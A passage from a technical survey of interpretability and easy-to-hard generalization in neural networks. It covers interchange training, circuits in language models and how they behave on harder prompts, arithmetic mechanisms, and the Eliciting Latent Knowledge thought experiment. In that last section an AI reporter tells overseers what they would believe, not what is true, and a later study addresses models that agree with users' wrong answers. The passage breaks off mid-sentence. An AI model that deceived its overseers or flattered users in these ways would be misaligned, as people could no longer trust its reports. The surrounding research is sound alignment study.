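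The causal model takes the identity of each digit as given and specifies only how the pointer selects one. Geiger and colleagues aligned the four digits with the four quarters of an early layer in ResNet18, a standard image network. They compared interchange training with ordinary training and two other ways of using the same causal model, which they call multi-task training and data augmentation. Multi-task training adds a readout for the digit in each corner. Data augmentation pastes a corner of one image into another and uses the causal model to label the result.

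| Training | Right answers, training images | Right answers, test images | Swaps that match, training images | Swaps that match, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0.0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| Readouts | 99.6% | 0.0% | 89.4% | 20.5% |
| Data augmentation | 99.4% | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange, same corner only | 99.4% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| Interchange, any corner | 99.6% | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
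| Interchange, any corner, with readouts | 99.6% | 96.0% | 99.1% | 96.6% |

When the training program copied states only between matching corners, the network matched the causal model on 99.5% of swaps between training images but still failed almost completely on the test. This directly demonstrates that a close match on easy problems doesn't make the method carry over to harder ones.

The network succeeded when the training program also copied states between different corners, a method Geiger and colleagues call typed interventions. Copying the state for a 2 from the bottom left to the top right gives the network something very like a 2 in the top right, which no training image contains. Creating such unfamiliar internal states can help in training, although it is a drawback when a swap is used as a test.

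The improvement therefore came mainly from training the network to treat the four corners as interchangeable. Data augmentation uses the same fact and does nearly as well without intervening on the internal state. The comparison with readouts is also a little unfair, because each corner had its own readout and nothing in that training linked them. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (2022) later used typed swaps to teach language models about the letters inside words, and separately tested them on tokens that were not in the training data.

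### New phrases and longer routes

The second task, ReaSCAN, is more relevant to harder problems. The network receives a command such as "walk to the small red circle" and a grid of objects, and outputs a sequence of actions. The causal model identifies the target's size, colour and shape from the command, finds the object, and calculates the horizontal and vertical distances to it. Geiger and colleagues aligned the size, colour and shape with three parts of the state that represents the command, and the two distances with the two halves of the state from which the network starts generating actions.

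The tests used four kinds of problem held out of training. Training included yellow circles and red squares but never "yellow square". It also left out small cylinders and targets to the south-west. For the length test, training routes had at most 10 actions and test routes had 11 to 13. Each score is the percentage of action sequences that were entirely correct, averaged over three runs.

| Training | New colour | New size | New direction | Longer routes |
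|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.0% | 41.7% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| Readouts | 76.9% | 39.5% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| Interchange | 74.1% | 65.7% | 0.3% | 10.2% |
| Interchange with readouts | 80.4% | 74.8% | 14.7% | 25.8% |

Interchange training alone clearly beat readouts alone only on new sizes. Combining the two worked best in every case, perhaps because a readout gives the aligned part a direct target, while the intervention loss affects it only through the final answer.

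Even the best network got about three-quarters of the longer routes wrong. Neither distance can exceed five squares, so a longer route mostly combines distances that the network has already seen separately. The problem may be that the causal model covers too little of the task. It treats the whole action sequence as one output, so training supervises the distances but not the procedure for turning them into ten or more actions, which has to run for more steps on a longer route.

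Swaps on the longer routes matched the causal model only 8.5% of the time. This suggests that the intended method had largely broken down, but it doesn't show where. A swap fails if the network tracks the distances incorrectly, or if it tracks them correctly but writes the wrong actions. On new sizes, where the best network answered 74.8% of problems correctly, 75.3% of swaps matched.

### Relations between sentences

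The third task asks whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker happily eats some stale bread" contradicts "some angry baker does not eat some bread". The causal model first compares the verb phrases. In this example, "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eat some bread". The model then uses that relation and the rest of both sentences to get the answer. The test uses new combinations of familiar words and phrases, chosen to be as difficult as possible while remaining solvable from the training data.

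BERT, a 12-layer pretrained language model from 2018, had reached about 90% accuracy on this task in earlier work. Geiger and colleagues aligned the relation between the verb phrases with BERT's state at the first sentence's verb. Interchange training raised accuracy on both the answers and the swaps to nearly 100% when the aligned state was in layer 6 or later, but it gave worse results in the first few layers.

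The network trained with data augmentation also gave essentially perfect answers, but very few of its swaps matched the causal model. It may have used a different method, or it may have stored the same relation somewhere else. The experiment doesn't show which, because a swap can fail when either the causal model or its alignment with the network is wrong.

### When the causal model is only approximately right

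The digit, navigation and sentence tasks are artificial, so a program can state their rules exactly. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, Esponera and Cinà (2025) tried a case where the rules are less certain. Their network predicts blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes at 30, 45, 60 and 120 minutes after breakfast. The causal model is a medical simulator that tracks 13 quantities, such as glucose in the intestine and insulin in the liver. The network has one module for each quantity, and the modules are connected much as the quantities are in the simulator.

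The simulator advances in small time steps, but the network makes its prediction in one pass. Esponera and Cinà therefore compressed the simulation into a single step. This created feedback loops, including one between glucose in the blood and glucose in the tissues, which they broke by removing some terms. They gave the intervention loss a weight of 0.75 and the ordinary loss a weight of 0.25.

With this simplified simulator, interchange training lowered the average squared error at all four times. At 30 minutes it fell from 301 to 256, so the typical error fell from 17.4 to about 16 mg/dL. The paper's text describes the reduction itself as about 16 mg/dL, but its table doesn't support that. Results varied considerably across the ten training runs, and there was too little data for a significance test.

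The simplified simulator also generated the correct answers in this experiment, so a lower error means that the network imitates that simulator better, not necessarily that it predicts real patients better. Removing the feedback noticeably changed the simulator's output, though Esponera and Cinà report that the differences stayed within clinically safe limits. Interchange training gave mixed results when the full simulator was the causal model. None of the four network designs improved on every measure at every time, and the smaller version of the main design had larger squared errors with interchange training than without it at 45, 60 and 120 minutes.

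Esponera and Cinà point out that interchange training will align a network with a flawed causal model just as it would with a correct one. The intervention loss can't reveal the flaw, because it measures only how well the network agrees with the causal model it was given. The loss can show which parts of that model the network has learned least well. In their study it never reached zero, and it was slightly higher for glucose in the blood and tissues, where the simulator's equations are especially complicated.

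### Forcing the answer through known states

Interchange training rewards a network for using a state but leaves other routes to the answer open. Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, released in August, built networks without other routes. The input is four numbers from 0 to 15, and the method is

$$z_2 = (a + b + c) \bmod 16, \qquad z_3 = (5z_2 + d) \bmod 16, \qquad y = z_3 \bmod 8.$$

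One module receives $a$, $b$ and $c$ and outputs one of 16 symbols for $z_2$. The next receives only that symbol and $d$, and outputs a symbol for $z_3$. The final module receives only $z_3$ and outputs the answer $y$. Belay trained the modules on the correct values of both states and the answer, and used interventions only to test the result.

For the input (1, 1, 2, 1), $z_2$ is 4, $z_3$ is 5 and the answer is 5. Changing $z_2$ to 12 should change $z_3$ to 13 and leave the answer at 5, because 13 and 5 have the same remainder when divided by 8. A test that looked only at the answer would miss the difference. Other interventions should change the answer in a predictable way. Five simple feed-forward networks and three transformers each passed all 28,672 intervention and control cases. (Belay's wider aim is to leave a detectable trace in a model's text of which internal state it used.)

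Belay also trained three ordinary transformers on answers alone. All were 100% accurate, but in the one that Belay examined, the best linear probe recovered $z_2$ only 23.8% of the time, against 6.25% by chance. A network trained on answers doesn't need to keep the full value of $z_2$, because the answer depends only on its remainder after division by 8. The best probe for that remainder was correct 45.5% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. The network may have combined all four inputs without computing $z_2$ first, or stored $z_2$ in a form that a linear probe can't read.

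The answer has to pass through $z_2$, so the network must use that state, but this doesn't show how each module works. The module for $z_3$ has only $16 \times 16 = 256$ possible inputs and could have memorized them all. That would be harmless for a range this small, because someone could check every case, as with Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's discrete networks. The check would still hold if the same module ran many times in a row. But Belay's networks always take the same two steps, and the held-out inputs came from the same range as the training inputs, so the experiment didn't test any problems harder than the training ones.

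### Choosing the causal model and the alignment

Interchange training needs more human knowledge than training on answers. Like a readout, it requires the correct value of an intermediate variable, but it also requires a rule for what should happen when that variable has a value that doesn't fit the rest of the problem. Once someone has written the rule, it can label millions of swaps, so the effort is worthwhile when the method is well understood.

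The alignment takes more trial and error. In the image network, each digit's state had to lie directly above that digit in the image, and aligning later layers didn't work. Geiger and colleagues report that the choice of alignment substantially affected how well the network generalized on ReaSCAN, and that performance depended on how they paired the problems. As with the positional encoding in the graph networks, developers might have to make these choices using easy problems alone. Easy problems may not reveal a bad choice, since the network trained with same-corner swaps looked as good on the training images as the networks that generalized.

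*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) tries to do without a causal model written by people. Its learner sees interventions and their effects, and has to work out what the parts of a network do. This could help when nobody knows how a network is organized, but it doesn't give the network a method that people have already checked.

Interchange training needs a causal model to supply counterfactual targets, so it can't be used on a hard task with no known method. Training on swaps between easy problems can still prepare a network for hard problems that rearrange the same parts, as the typed swaps did for digits in new corners, but it can't teach a step that the easy method never uses.

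Geiger and colleagues measured how often swaps inside their networks matched the causal model on the held-out problems, including the longer routes. Esponera and Cinà and Belay also tested interventions on new inputs, but those inputs were no harder than the ones in training.

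## Circuits in pretrained language models when problems get harder

Geiger and colleagues chose a causal model first and then trained a network to match it. An ordinary language model develops its methods through training on large amounts of text, without anyone choosing them, so researchers infer the methods afterward. They find a circuit that accounts for the model's answers to simple prompts and describe the method it seems to follow. They can then check whether the description still fits when the prompts get harder.

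### A circuit for naming the right person

GPT-2 small completes "When Tom and Lucy went to the park, Tom gave a book to" with "Lucy", a task researchers call indirect object identification. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the model's answers to 26 of its 144 attention heads. On their account, the circuit finds the names in the text, rules out any that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Some heads detect that "Tom" is repeated, others use that signal to turn attention away from "Tom", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

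This method should fail if both names occur twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested it on two such variants in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. One inserts "Lucy was happy" before Tom gives the book, and the other also adds "Lucy sat on a bench". Neither variant is harder for a person. In the table, each score is the average log-probability of the right name minus that of the wrong one.

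| Prompt | Whole model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy named once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Lucy named twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Lucy named three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The whole model's scores correspond to odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name on the original task, and 8 to 1 and 3 to 1 on the two variants. The variants are harder for the model, but it still usually succeeds. Surprisingly, the original circuit, which should have failed on both variants, did better on them than the model it is supposed to explain.

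Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test, which ablates every connection outside the circuit. In the original prompts only Tom's name is repeated, so the circuit includes the connections from the second "Tom" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from other words. On the new prompts, the test therefore blocks the signal that Lucy's name is repeated too. The circuit rules out only "Tom" and gives "Lucy". The researchers call this S2 Hacking, after the label for the second mention of the subject. It happens only in the isolated circuit, where one of the heads that turn attention away from a name attends more than twice as much to the repeated "Tom" as to the repeated "Lucy". In the whole model, the same head attends about equally to both.

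To find out how the whole model handles the variants, they repeated the original circuit search on the new prompts. The search found the same 26 heads and 110 connections for both variants, plus 10 new connections for the first and 20 for the second. The new connections carry the signals from the extra mentions of Lucy. With them, the circuit is less accurate but behaves much more like the full model.

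Every component was still in use on the harder prompts, but the three-step description no longer explains the answers, because ruling out repeated names would leave none. Something else must determine which of the two names the model picks. One early head seems to favour whichever name comes first, and the model's score was 2.83 when the right name came first but only 1.20 when it came second, even though the order of the names has nothing to do with who received the book. Someone who had checked the three-step method on the original prompts, and then learned that all 26 heads were still in use on the harder ones, would have wrongly concluded that the method still explained the answers.

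### Comparing circuits across problem sizes

A wider comparison needs a way to measure how similar two circuits are. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposed one. (This is Alan Sun, not the first author of *OMEGA* or of the Llemma study.) Instead of deciding which connections belong to a circuit, Sun gives every connection $e$ a score:

$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\left[L(M_{-e}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\right]$$

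Here $M(x)$ is the model's output on problem $x$, $M_{-e}(x)$ is its output with connection $e$ ablated, $y$ is the correct answer and $L$ is a measure of performance. The full set of scores is a soft circuit.

Sun then divides a task into subtasks, such as sums of different lengths, and computes a soft circuit $c_s$ for each subtask $s$. A model is $\varepsilon$-stable on the task if

$$\inf_{\mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{s, s' \sim \mathcal{S}}\left[\rho(c_s, c_{s'})\right] > \varepsilon$$

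where $\mathcal{S}$ ranges over the chosen ways of dividing the task, and $s$ and $s'$ are subtasks drawn in proportion to how often they occur. The similarity $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. Two soft circuits count as equivalent at level $\alpha$ if their correlation is at least $\alpha$.

The main case study is addition in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model with about 79,000 connections, counted this way. Sun computed a soft circuit for each of the 64 combinations of digit lengths, with one to eight digits in each number. At a threshold of 0.6, the combinations fell into roughly five groups: numbers of equal length, lengths that differ by one digit, a longer first number, a longer second number, and a single-digit second number. At 0.4 they formed one group, and near 1 they were all separate.

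Accuracy differed between the groups in ways that size alone doesn't explain. The model got 70% of sums right when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one, but 47% when the order was reversed. It got 48% right with two seven-digit numbers, but only 22% on the smaller problem of a six-digit number followed by a seven-digit one. Sun takes this as a sign that the model hasn't learned that the order of the numbers doesn't matter. Alternatively, the model may have trouble matching up the columns when the lengths differ, which would resemble the copying and lookup errors of models that write out their working.

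A similar circuit doesn't guarantee right answers either. Sums of two equally long numbers stayed in one group from two digits to eight, while accuracy fell from 94% to 22%. Sun found that accuracy within a group falls smoothly, as one would expect if the model repeats the same operations and makes errors at a steady rate. If so, the model's method persists on longer sums even when its answers are wrong. However, the groups link sums through chains of pairs with similar circuits, so the circuits for the shortest and longest sums in a group may be less similar than the threshold suggests.

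The second case study changes the form of the problem as well as its size. Phi-1.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, had to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not True)". If an expression contains only "not", adding brackets never changes its value. But the model's soft circuits for expressions with and without brackets differed significantly, and adding brackets reduced its performance by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", brackets can change the value. For example, "not False and False" is false, while "not (False and False)" is true. The circuits differed for these expressions too, but performance varied much less.

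Sun therefore counts the difference as a fault in the first case and as appropriate in the second. That judgement depends on knowing which problems call for the same method, and people wouldn't know this about a task they can't solve themselves.

Soft circuits also locate a computation without identifying it. Sun accepts that the measure would count two sets of connections as different even though both could carry out column addition. The opposite error, treating different methods as the same, matters more for easy-to-hard transfer. If full carrying and the one-column rule used the same heads and feed-forward layers, switching from one to the other might hardly change the ranking.

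### Shared components and shared methods

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested how much one can infer from the reuse of components. They studied five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families on six tasks: addition, logical expressions, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice task about copying colours, and the easy and challenging sets of ARC science questions.

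For each of 1,000 examples per task, they picked the 10% of components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) that mattered most to the answer. The task's circuit was the set of components picked in at least half of the examples. They did the same for neurons, the individual units inside the feed-forward blocks. They repeated everything with two methods of scoring importance, EAP-IG and RelP.

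| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's selection that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost when ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of components were consistent across a task's examples but hardly specific to that task. Removing a different task's circuit did nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks, which probably do general work that almost any task needs. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their task, but few neurons recurred across its examples.

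The scoring method also mattered a great deal. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the two methods' component circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. Whether a circuit appears to have stayed the same therefore depends on which method found it and on whether it consists of components or neurons.

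The consistency figures pool easy and hard examples of each task, so they don't show whether circuits persist as problems get harder. The closest comparison by difficulty is between the two ARC sets. Their neuron circuits overlapped, while those of nearly every other pair of tasks had almost no overlap. The multiple-choice format probably doesn't explain this, since the colour task has it too. But the shared neurons might reflect the questions' school-science content rather than a shared method of answering them.

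The low specificity is the more important result for the proposal to train on easy tasks. If unrelated tasks use most of the same components, finding that the model also uses them on a hard problem is weak evidence that it is using the method it used on an easy one. The heads for indirect object identification are better evidence, because researchers traced separate connections and worked out what each group of heads does. Even there, reuse of the heads didn't mean that the described method had carried over.

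### Addition by many narrow rules

Addition is easier to study because people know what the right method would look like inside a model, but pretrained models may not use that method even on small numbers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems such as 226 − 68. They used only numbers between 0 and 1,000, which Llama3-8B reads and writes as single tokens.

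A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt. The feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers are enough to account for most of the model's performance on each operation.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of answers in that range. Others depend on a single number, such as whether the first number is even. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to such a pattern and called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

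Many vague rules can combine to give a precise answer. Suppose one neuron favours results from 150 to 180, another those that end in 8, and a third those from 140 to 160. Only 158 fits all three, and it is the answer to 226 − 68. This calculation doesn't involve subtracting column by column or borrowing.

Ablations support the account. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, while accuracy on other problems fell less. The remaining accuracy makes sense if each answer depends on several patterns. Removing neurons for many of a problem's patterns together reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for patterns that didn't apply.

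They also looked at why the method fails. When the model got a problem wrong, the matching neurons gave somewhat less total support to the correct answer, because some didn't respond when they should have or promoted the right number too weakly. A lack of rules wasn't the cause, since these problems had slightly more matching neurons than the ones the model got right.

Pythia-6.9B's developers released copies of the model from throughout its training. These heuristics already explained most of the model's arithmetic at the earliest point when it was good at arithmetic, so they apparently didn't replace a more systematic method during training.

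A neuron that makes results from 150 to 180 more likely doesn't help with a sum in the millions. Column addition handles longer numbers by repeating a step, but a bag of heuristics needs more rules or a way to apply the old ones to part of a number. Nikankin and colleagues didn't test longer numbers, and they warn that models that read numbers one digit at a time may work differently.

Baeumel and colleagues tested models that write numbers one digit at a time, such as Mistral-7B, as well as models that write several digits per token. All of them seemed to look only one column ahead for a carry. Problems can get harder for such a model without getting longer. Baeumel and colleagues define the one-column rule for sums of several numbers as well as two. With $k$ numbers (up to ten), the carry into a column can be anything from 0 to $k - 1$. A model that looks at one column without knowing the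 carry into it can't be sure what it passes on if the last digit of that column's total is at least $10 - (k - 1)$. For random digits, the share of uncertain columns is

$$\frac{k-1}{10}$$

or 10% for two numbers, 20% for three and 30% for four. For example, a column of 3, 3 and 2 adds up to 8. It passes on a carry if it receives 2 from the right, but not if it receives 0 or 1. The mechanism could therefore persist unchanged as people add more numbers to the sum, and its answers would still get steadily worse.

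### Reading carries and swapping them

If a model does carry, researchers should be able to find the carry and change it. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tried this in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers also released versions from earlier stages of its training. Dalton mainly compared an early version, fine-tuned on example answers, with the final one, which was also trained on human-style preferences and with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

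The problems were sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers. All versions were at least 97% accurate with two digits, but accuracy at six digits ranged from 60% to 73%. Problems with long chains of carries were the easiest, with accuracy of 97% or more. The hardest had digits that suggested a long chain of carries but didn't produce one. The model may recognize sums like 9999 + 1, the only four-digit test problem that also appeared in the public data for these later stages of training. A test made of long carry chains can therefore be too easy if the chains have a familiar form.

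Probes could predict the carries to some extent. At the end of the prompt, they correctly predicted the carry into a column 71% of the time in the early version and 74% in the final one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two-thirds of the way through the model's written working, the figures were 57% and 61%, hardly better than guessing. These scores combine all three problem lengths, and only 16 of the final version's 116 test problems had six digits, because that version often didn't finish its working on long sums.

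Dalton then tried to change the carry in three ways. The first was to move the model's activations along the direction the probe had found. This made the answer for the opposite carry no more likely than moving them in random directions did.

The second was an interchange intervention that learns which part of the activations to swap. It used pairs of four-digit sums like these:

```
3142 + 2235 = 5377    2 + 5 = 7, no carry into the tens
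3148 + 2239 = 5387    8 + 9 = 17, carry 1 into the tens
```

Both sums have a 7 in the units column, and neither tens column passes on a carry. Copying only the carry from the second sum into the first should change 5377 to 5387. After training on 1,024 pairs, the swap produced the predicted answer for 1 of 64 new pairs (1.6%) in the early version and 8 of 64 (12.5%) in the final version. In the early version, the swap often changed other digits too.

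The third method was direct patching, which copied all the activations at a late layer for the eight tokens just before the model worked out the column. It never produced the predicted answer in 64 pairs. In a smaller, exploratory sample of working that the model had written naturally, patching made the predicted digit slightly more likely.

One explanation for these failures is that the model doesn't store a carry. If it adds with a bag of heuristics, for example, a probe might pick up patterns correlated with the carry, and there would be no single quantity to swap. But the results don't establish this. The carry could be spread over several tokens or layers, so that a swap in one place leaves other copies intact, or it could have a form that a linear method can't isolate. The swaps may also have been in the wrong places, or the training may have failed to find the right part of the activations.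 The learned swap replaced about half of the model's internal state at one position, so it is less likely to have missed a carry stored there.

Another experiment suggests that the model can get a carry from more than one place in its written working. Dalton stopped the model from attending to the step that used a carry, which changed its answers little more than hiding a random step did. Also hiding the previous step, which usually states the carry, changed the final version's answers significantly more than hiding a random pair of steps did. Other digits changed too, so the effect can't be due to the carry alone.

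None of the swaps compared lengths, and the learned swap used only four-digit numbers. Testing whether a mechanism persists on harder problems requires first finding it on easy ones, and nobody has yet done that for carries in Olmo-3.

### Learning length from a related task

A model can sometimes handle longer inputs on one task because it was trained on a related task at that length. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers on several tasks at once, with only short examples of the main task. Models trained on addition alone, with numbers of up to 16 digits, failed to add longer numbers. When the training also included subtraction with numbers of up to 32 digits, the best models could add numbers of up to about 32 digits.

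Two simpler auxiliary tasks had the same effect. In one, the model adds each column and ignores carries. In the other, it marks which columns receive a carry. For 445 + 257, the first gives 692 and the second gives 110. Adding these digit by digit and keeping only the last digit of each result gives 702, the correct sum. The auxiliary tasks therefore teach the two main parts of the method at the full length, and the model only has to combine them on longer sums. Training with just one of them helped less.

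The effect also appeared with strings and mazes. Practice at finding the shortest path in larger mazes helped models search them step by step, and practice at searching larger mazes step by step helped models find the shortest path. Seeing longer inputs alone was not enough, since an auxiliary task that only involved copying the first of two long numbers didn't improve addition.

The transfer was unreliable, though. Models that differed only in their random starting weights gave very different results, and accuracy at the new lengths rose and fell during training. Transfer worked best when the auxiliary examples were no more than twice as long as the main ones, and it rarely extended beyond the auxiliary task's range. The method also requires correct answers to a related task at the harder level, so it can't be used where nobody can supply them.

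The same pattern held in SmolLM-360M, a small pretrained language model. Cai and colleagues also took checkpoints from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned them on short sums and small mazes, without any auxiliary task. The later checkpoints did better on longer sums and larger mazes. Pretraining on text and code may therefore help in the way a related task does, although it could also have improved the model in other ways.

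To see whether the tasks shared a mechanism, they replaced the output of each attention head in the six-layer models with its average and recorded how much accuracy fell on each task, which mapped the heads each task depends on. During training, the two tasks' maps became more alike as the main task's performance on longer inputs approached the auxiliary task's. This held for arithmetic and strings, but not for addition paired with the copying task. A more direct comparison of where the heads attend showed the same relationship for arithmetic but not for strings.

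This is a correlation, and sharing heads could as easily result from successful transfer as cause it. Cai and colleagues didn't test whether forcing the tasks to share heads would improve transfer, or whether the shared heads do the same thing in both tasks. They also made these comparisons only in the small models they had trained from scratch.

Nainani and colleagues looked most closely inside a pretrained model on harder prompts, tracing each group of heads. Sun scored every connection in Gemma-2-2B on sums of up to eight digits. Dalton probed sums of two, four and six digits, but the pooled scores don't show whether the same representation was present at each length. Nikankin and colleagues used only numbers up to 1,000, and Li and Subramani didn't separate their examples by difficulty.

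## Problems that need a method people do not know

In most of the experiments so far, the hard problems needed only more steps of a known method. When nobody can state a method for the hard problems, no experiment can directly test whether the right one carries over. Researchers instead have an argument about what training on easy data can determine, and experiments on problems whose method they know but did not include in the training.

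### A translator and a simulated person

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) makes the argument with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, takes a plan of action and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly about plans they can't follow.

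Two very different reporters would do equally well in training. The direct translator finds the predictor's record of where the diamond is and puts it into words. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that.

| Situation | Person watching the video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the diamond stays in plain view | Safe | Safe | Safe |
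| Training: a clumsy thief takes it on camera | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| Later: a thief feeds the camera a fake picture first | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

If $T$ is the translator, $H$ the simulator and $E$ the set of questions that people can judge correctly, then

$$T(x) = H(x) \text{ for every } x \in E$$

and any loss that scores only answers to those questions is the same for both. More questions of the same kind can't separate them. If people sometimes label a situation wrongly, the simulator even has the lower loss, because it copies their mistakes.

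The same argument applies to pathways. Suppose people also supply the facts they note on the way to an answer, such as whether anyone came near the diamond. In the training situations those facts are true, so both reporters can match them. If the loss also rewards the network for deriving each fact from the video as a person would, it favours the simulator, which uses that method. The simulator is an example of persistence because it keeps using the human method on a problem where that method fails.

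Addition does not have this problem because carrying gives the right sum at any length, so simulating a careful person who carries gives the same answers as adding correctly. The argument matters for tasks where the method people know stops being reliable.

### Simplicity, penalties and more varied data

One reply is that training tends to find simple solutions, and the translator may be simpler than the simulator because it only has to locate a few facts in the predictor, while the simulator needs a model of human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues answer that the model of human reasoning doesn't have to grow with the predictor, but the translation can. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, the translator needs a long definition of "the diamond is in the room" in terms of atoms. For a large enough predictor, simulating a person could be simpler than translating.

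Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that simplicity may remove scattered errors in human feedback but not systematic ones, because a simple habit such as agreeing with the user can lower the loss enough for training to favor it. They attached a description of the grader to each training example, then tested the model with the description of a stricter grader than any in training. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to judge whether a user's one-digit sum was right. It wrongly accepted the user's answer on 21.6% of problems, compared with 47.9% after training without descriptions, although three of the nine runs failed to improve.

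This is a much easier test than the vault. Rejecting a wrong sum earned 1 point and accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the grader, so the honest answer already earned more with the less gullible graders in training.

Developers could also add a regularizer, which penalizes some feature of the computation that the simulator is more likely to have. A penalty on computing time should favor the translator, which can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. But if the human reasoning in the training examples takes little computation to simulate, searching through a huge predictor could still take longer. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about overcoming this counterexample than the earlier ones in their report, because a cleverly chosen dataset might make the reasoning hard enough to simulate that the penalty favors the translator.

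Another penalty would discourage the reporter from reading the end of the predictor's computation, where the predicted video appears. A counterexample is a thief who hacks the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. At that point the predictor may already contain enough information to tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it is, so the dishonest answer is available before the honest one. A reporter could also get around a penalty for inconsistent answers across similar situations by learning to pass whatever consistency checks people apply.

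The remaining reply is to train on more varied cases. A person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and label the result truthfully. This rules out a reporter that copies an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates the best reasoning people could do with what they know, because the operator's tricks all come from human knowledge too. AI assistants could extend that knowledge, but explaining everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor did.

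These are worst-case arguments. Each counterexample describes a possible model on which a strategy fails, but doesn't show that ordinary training would produce that model. Christiano and colleagues don't claim the problem is hopeless, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%. Which computation training produces is an empirical question that experiments have so far addressed only indirectly.

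### One procedure in three forms

A model that has learned a procedure should be able to use it when the same problem is written differently. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* tests this with planning problems. In one, a person collecting bacteria puts on a left glove (20 seconds) and a right glove (20 seconds), cuts a sample (15 minutes), bags it (10 seconds), closes the bag (5 seconds), labels it (2 minutes) and stores it (20 minutes). With unlimited help, both gloves can go on at once, so the shortest time is 37 minutes 35 seconds. The procedure is to find the slowest chain of steps that have to happen in order.

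The researchers wrote each problem in English, as a graph (a list of which steps lead to which) and as Python code. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families on one form and tested them on all three. Accuracy rose on the form used in training but often collapsed on the others, even though the procedure was the same. When given a plan in English, a small Qwen model trained on graphs added up the times of all the steps. On the bacteria problem, that would give 37 minutes 55 seconds.

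Size was much less of an obstacle. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen models on plans whose graphs had at most 14 steps and links in total. Every training method except fine-tuning on bare answers improved accuracy on larger plans in the same form. Training on one form barely improved accuracy on others and sometimes reduced it.

Training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on graphs first and then on English worked better than training it on English alone. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning on each, the model got 78.2% of the English problems right, compared with 69.8% after 80 steps on English alone. It scored 43.1% when the order was reversed and 38.2% when the training mixed graphs and English. Starting with code didn't help on these plans, probably because the model learned the code version slowly.

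In the examples the researchers compared, the two-stage model considered several chains of steps, while the model trained only on English picked one. On the bacteria problem, the two-stage model also listed both chains correctly, but it then made an arithmetic mistake and answered 55 minutes 30 seconds. An accuracy score would count this as a failure even though the written method was right.

The two-stage result gives the proposal only limited support, because the second stage used English problems with known answers. Graph training made English training more effective but didn't replace it. Developers might not have such answers for a task with no known method. Transfer was also poor even though the procedure stayed the same, so transfer to a task that needs a different procedure should be harder still.

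### New combinations and new strategies

In *OMEGA*, Sun and colleagues changed the procedure needed to solve the problems. Besides the larger problems and new strategies described earlier, they tested new combinations of strategies, using 40 problem templates, each built around one strategy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time.

The gains on larger versions depended heavily on the subject. Accuracy on one kind of logic puzzle started at 30% and rose by 61 points at the trained sizes and 53 points at the next size up. In geometry, the corresponding gains were 31 and 8 points. The gains also disappeared as size increased. When the model trained on the first four levels of a task about common factors, its accuracy on the fifth level stayed at 3%.

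For the combinations, the model was trained on two skills separately, such as finding the greatest common factor of two integers and finding the roots of a polynomial. In that example, the test problem is to find the greatest common factor of $x^5 + x^3 - x^2 - 1$ and $x^4 - 3x^2 - 4$, which is $x^2 + 1$. Training greatly improved the separate skills but seldom improved performance on problems that combined them.

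The problems that need a new strategy look like the training problems but defeat the usual approach. A training problem might be to solve

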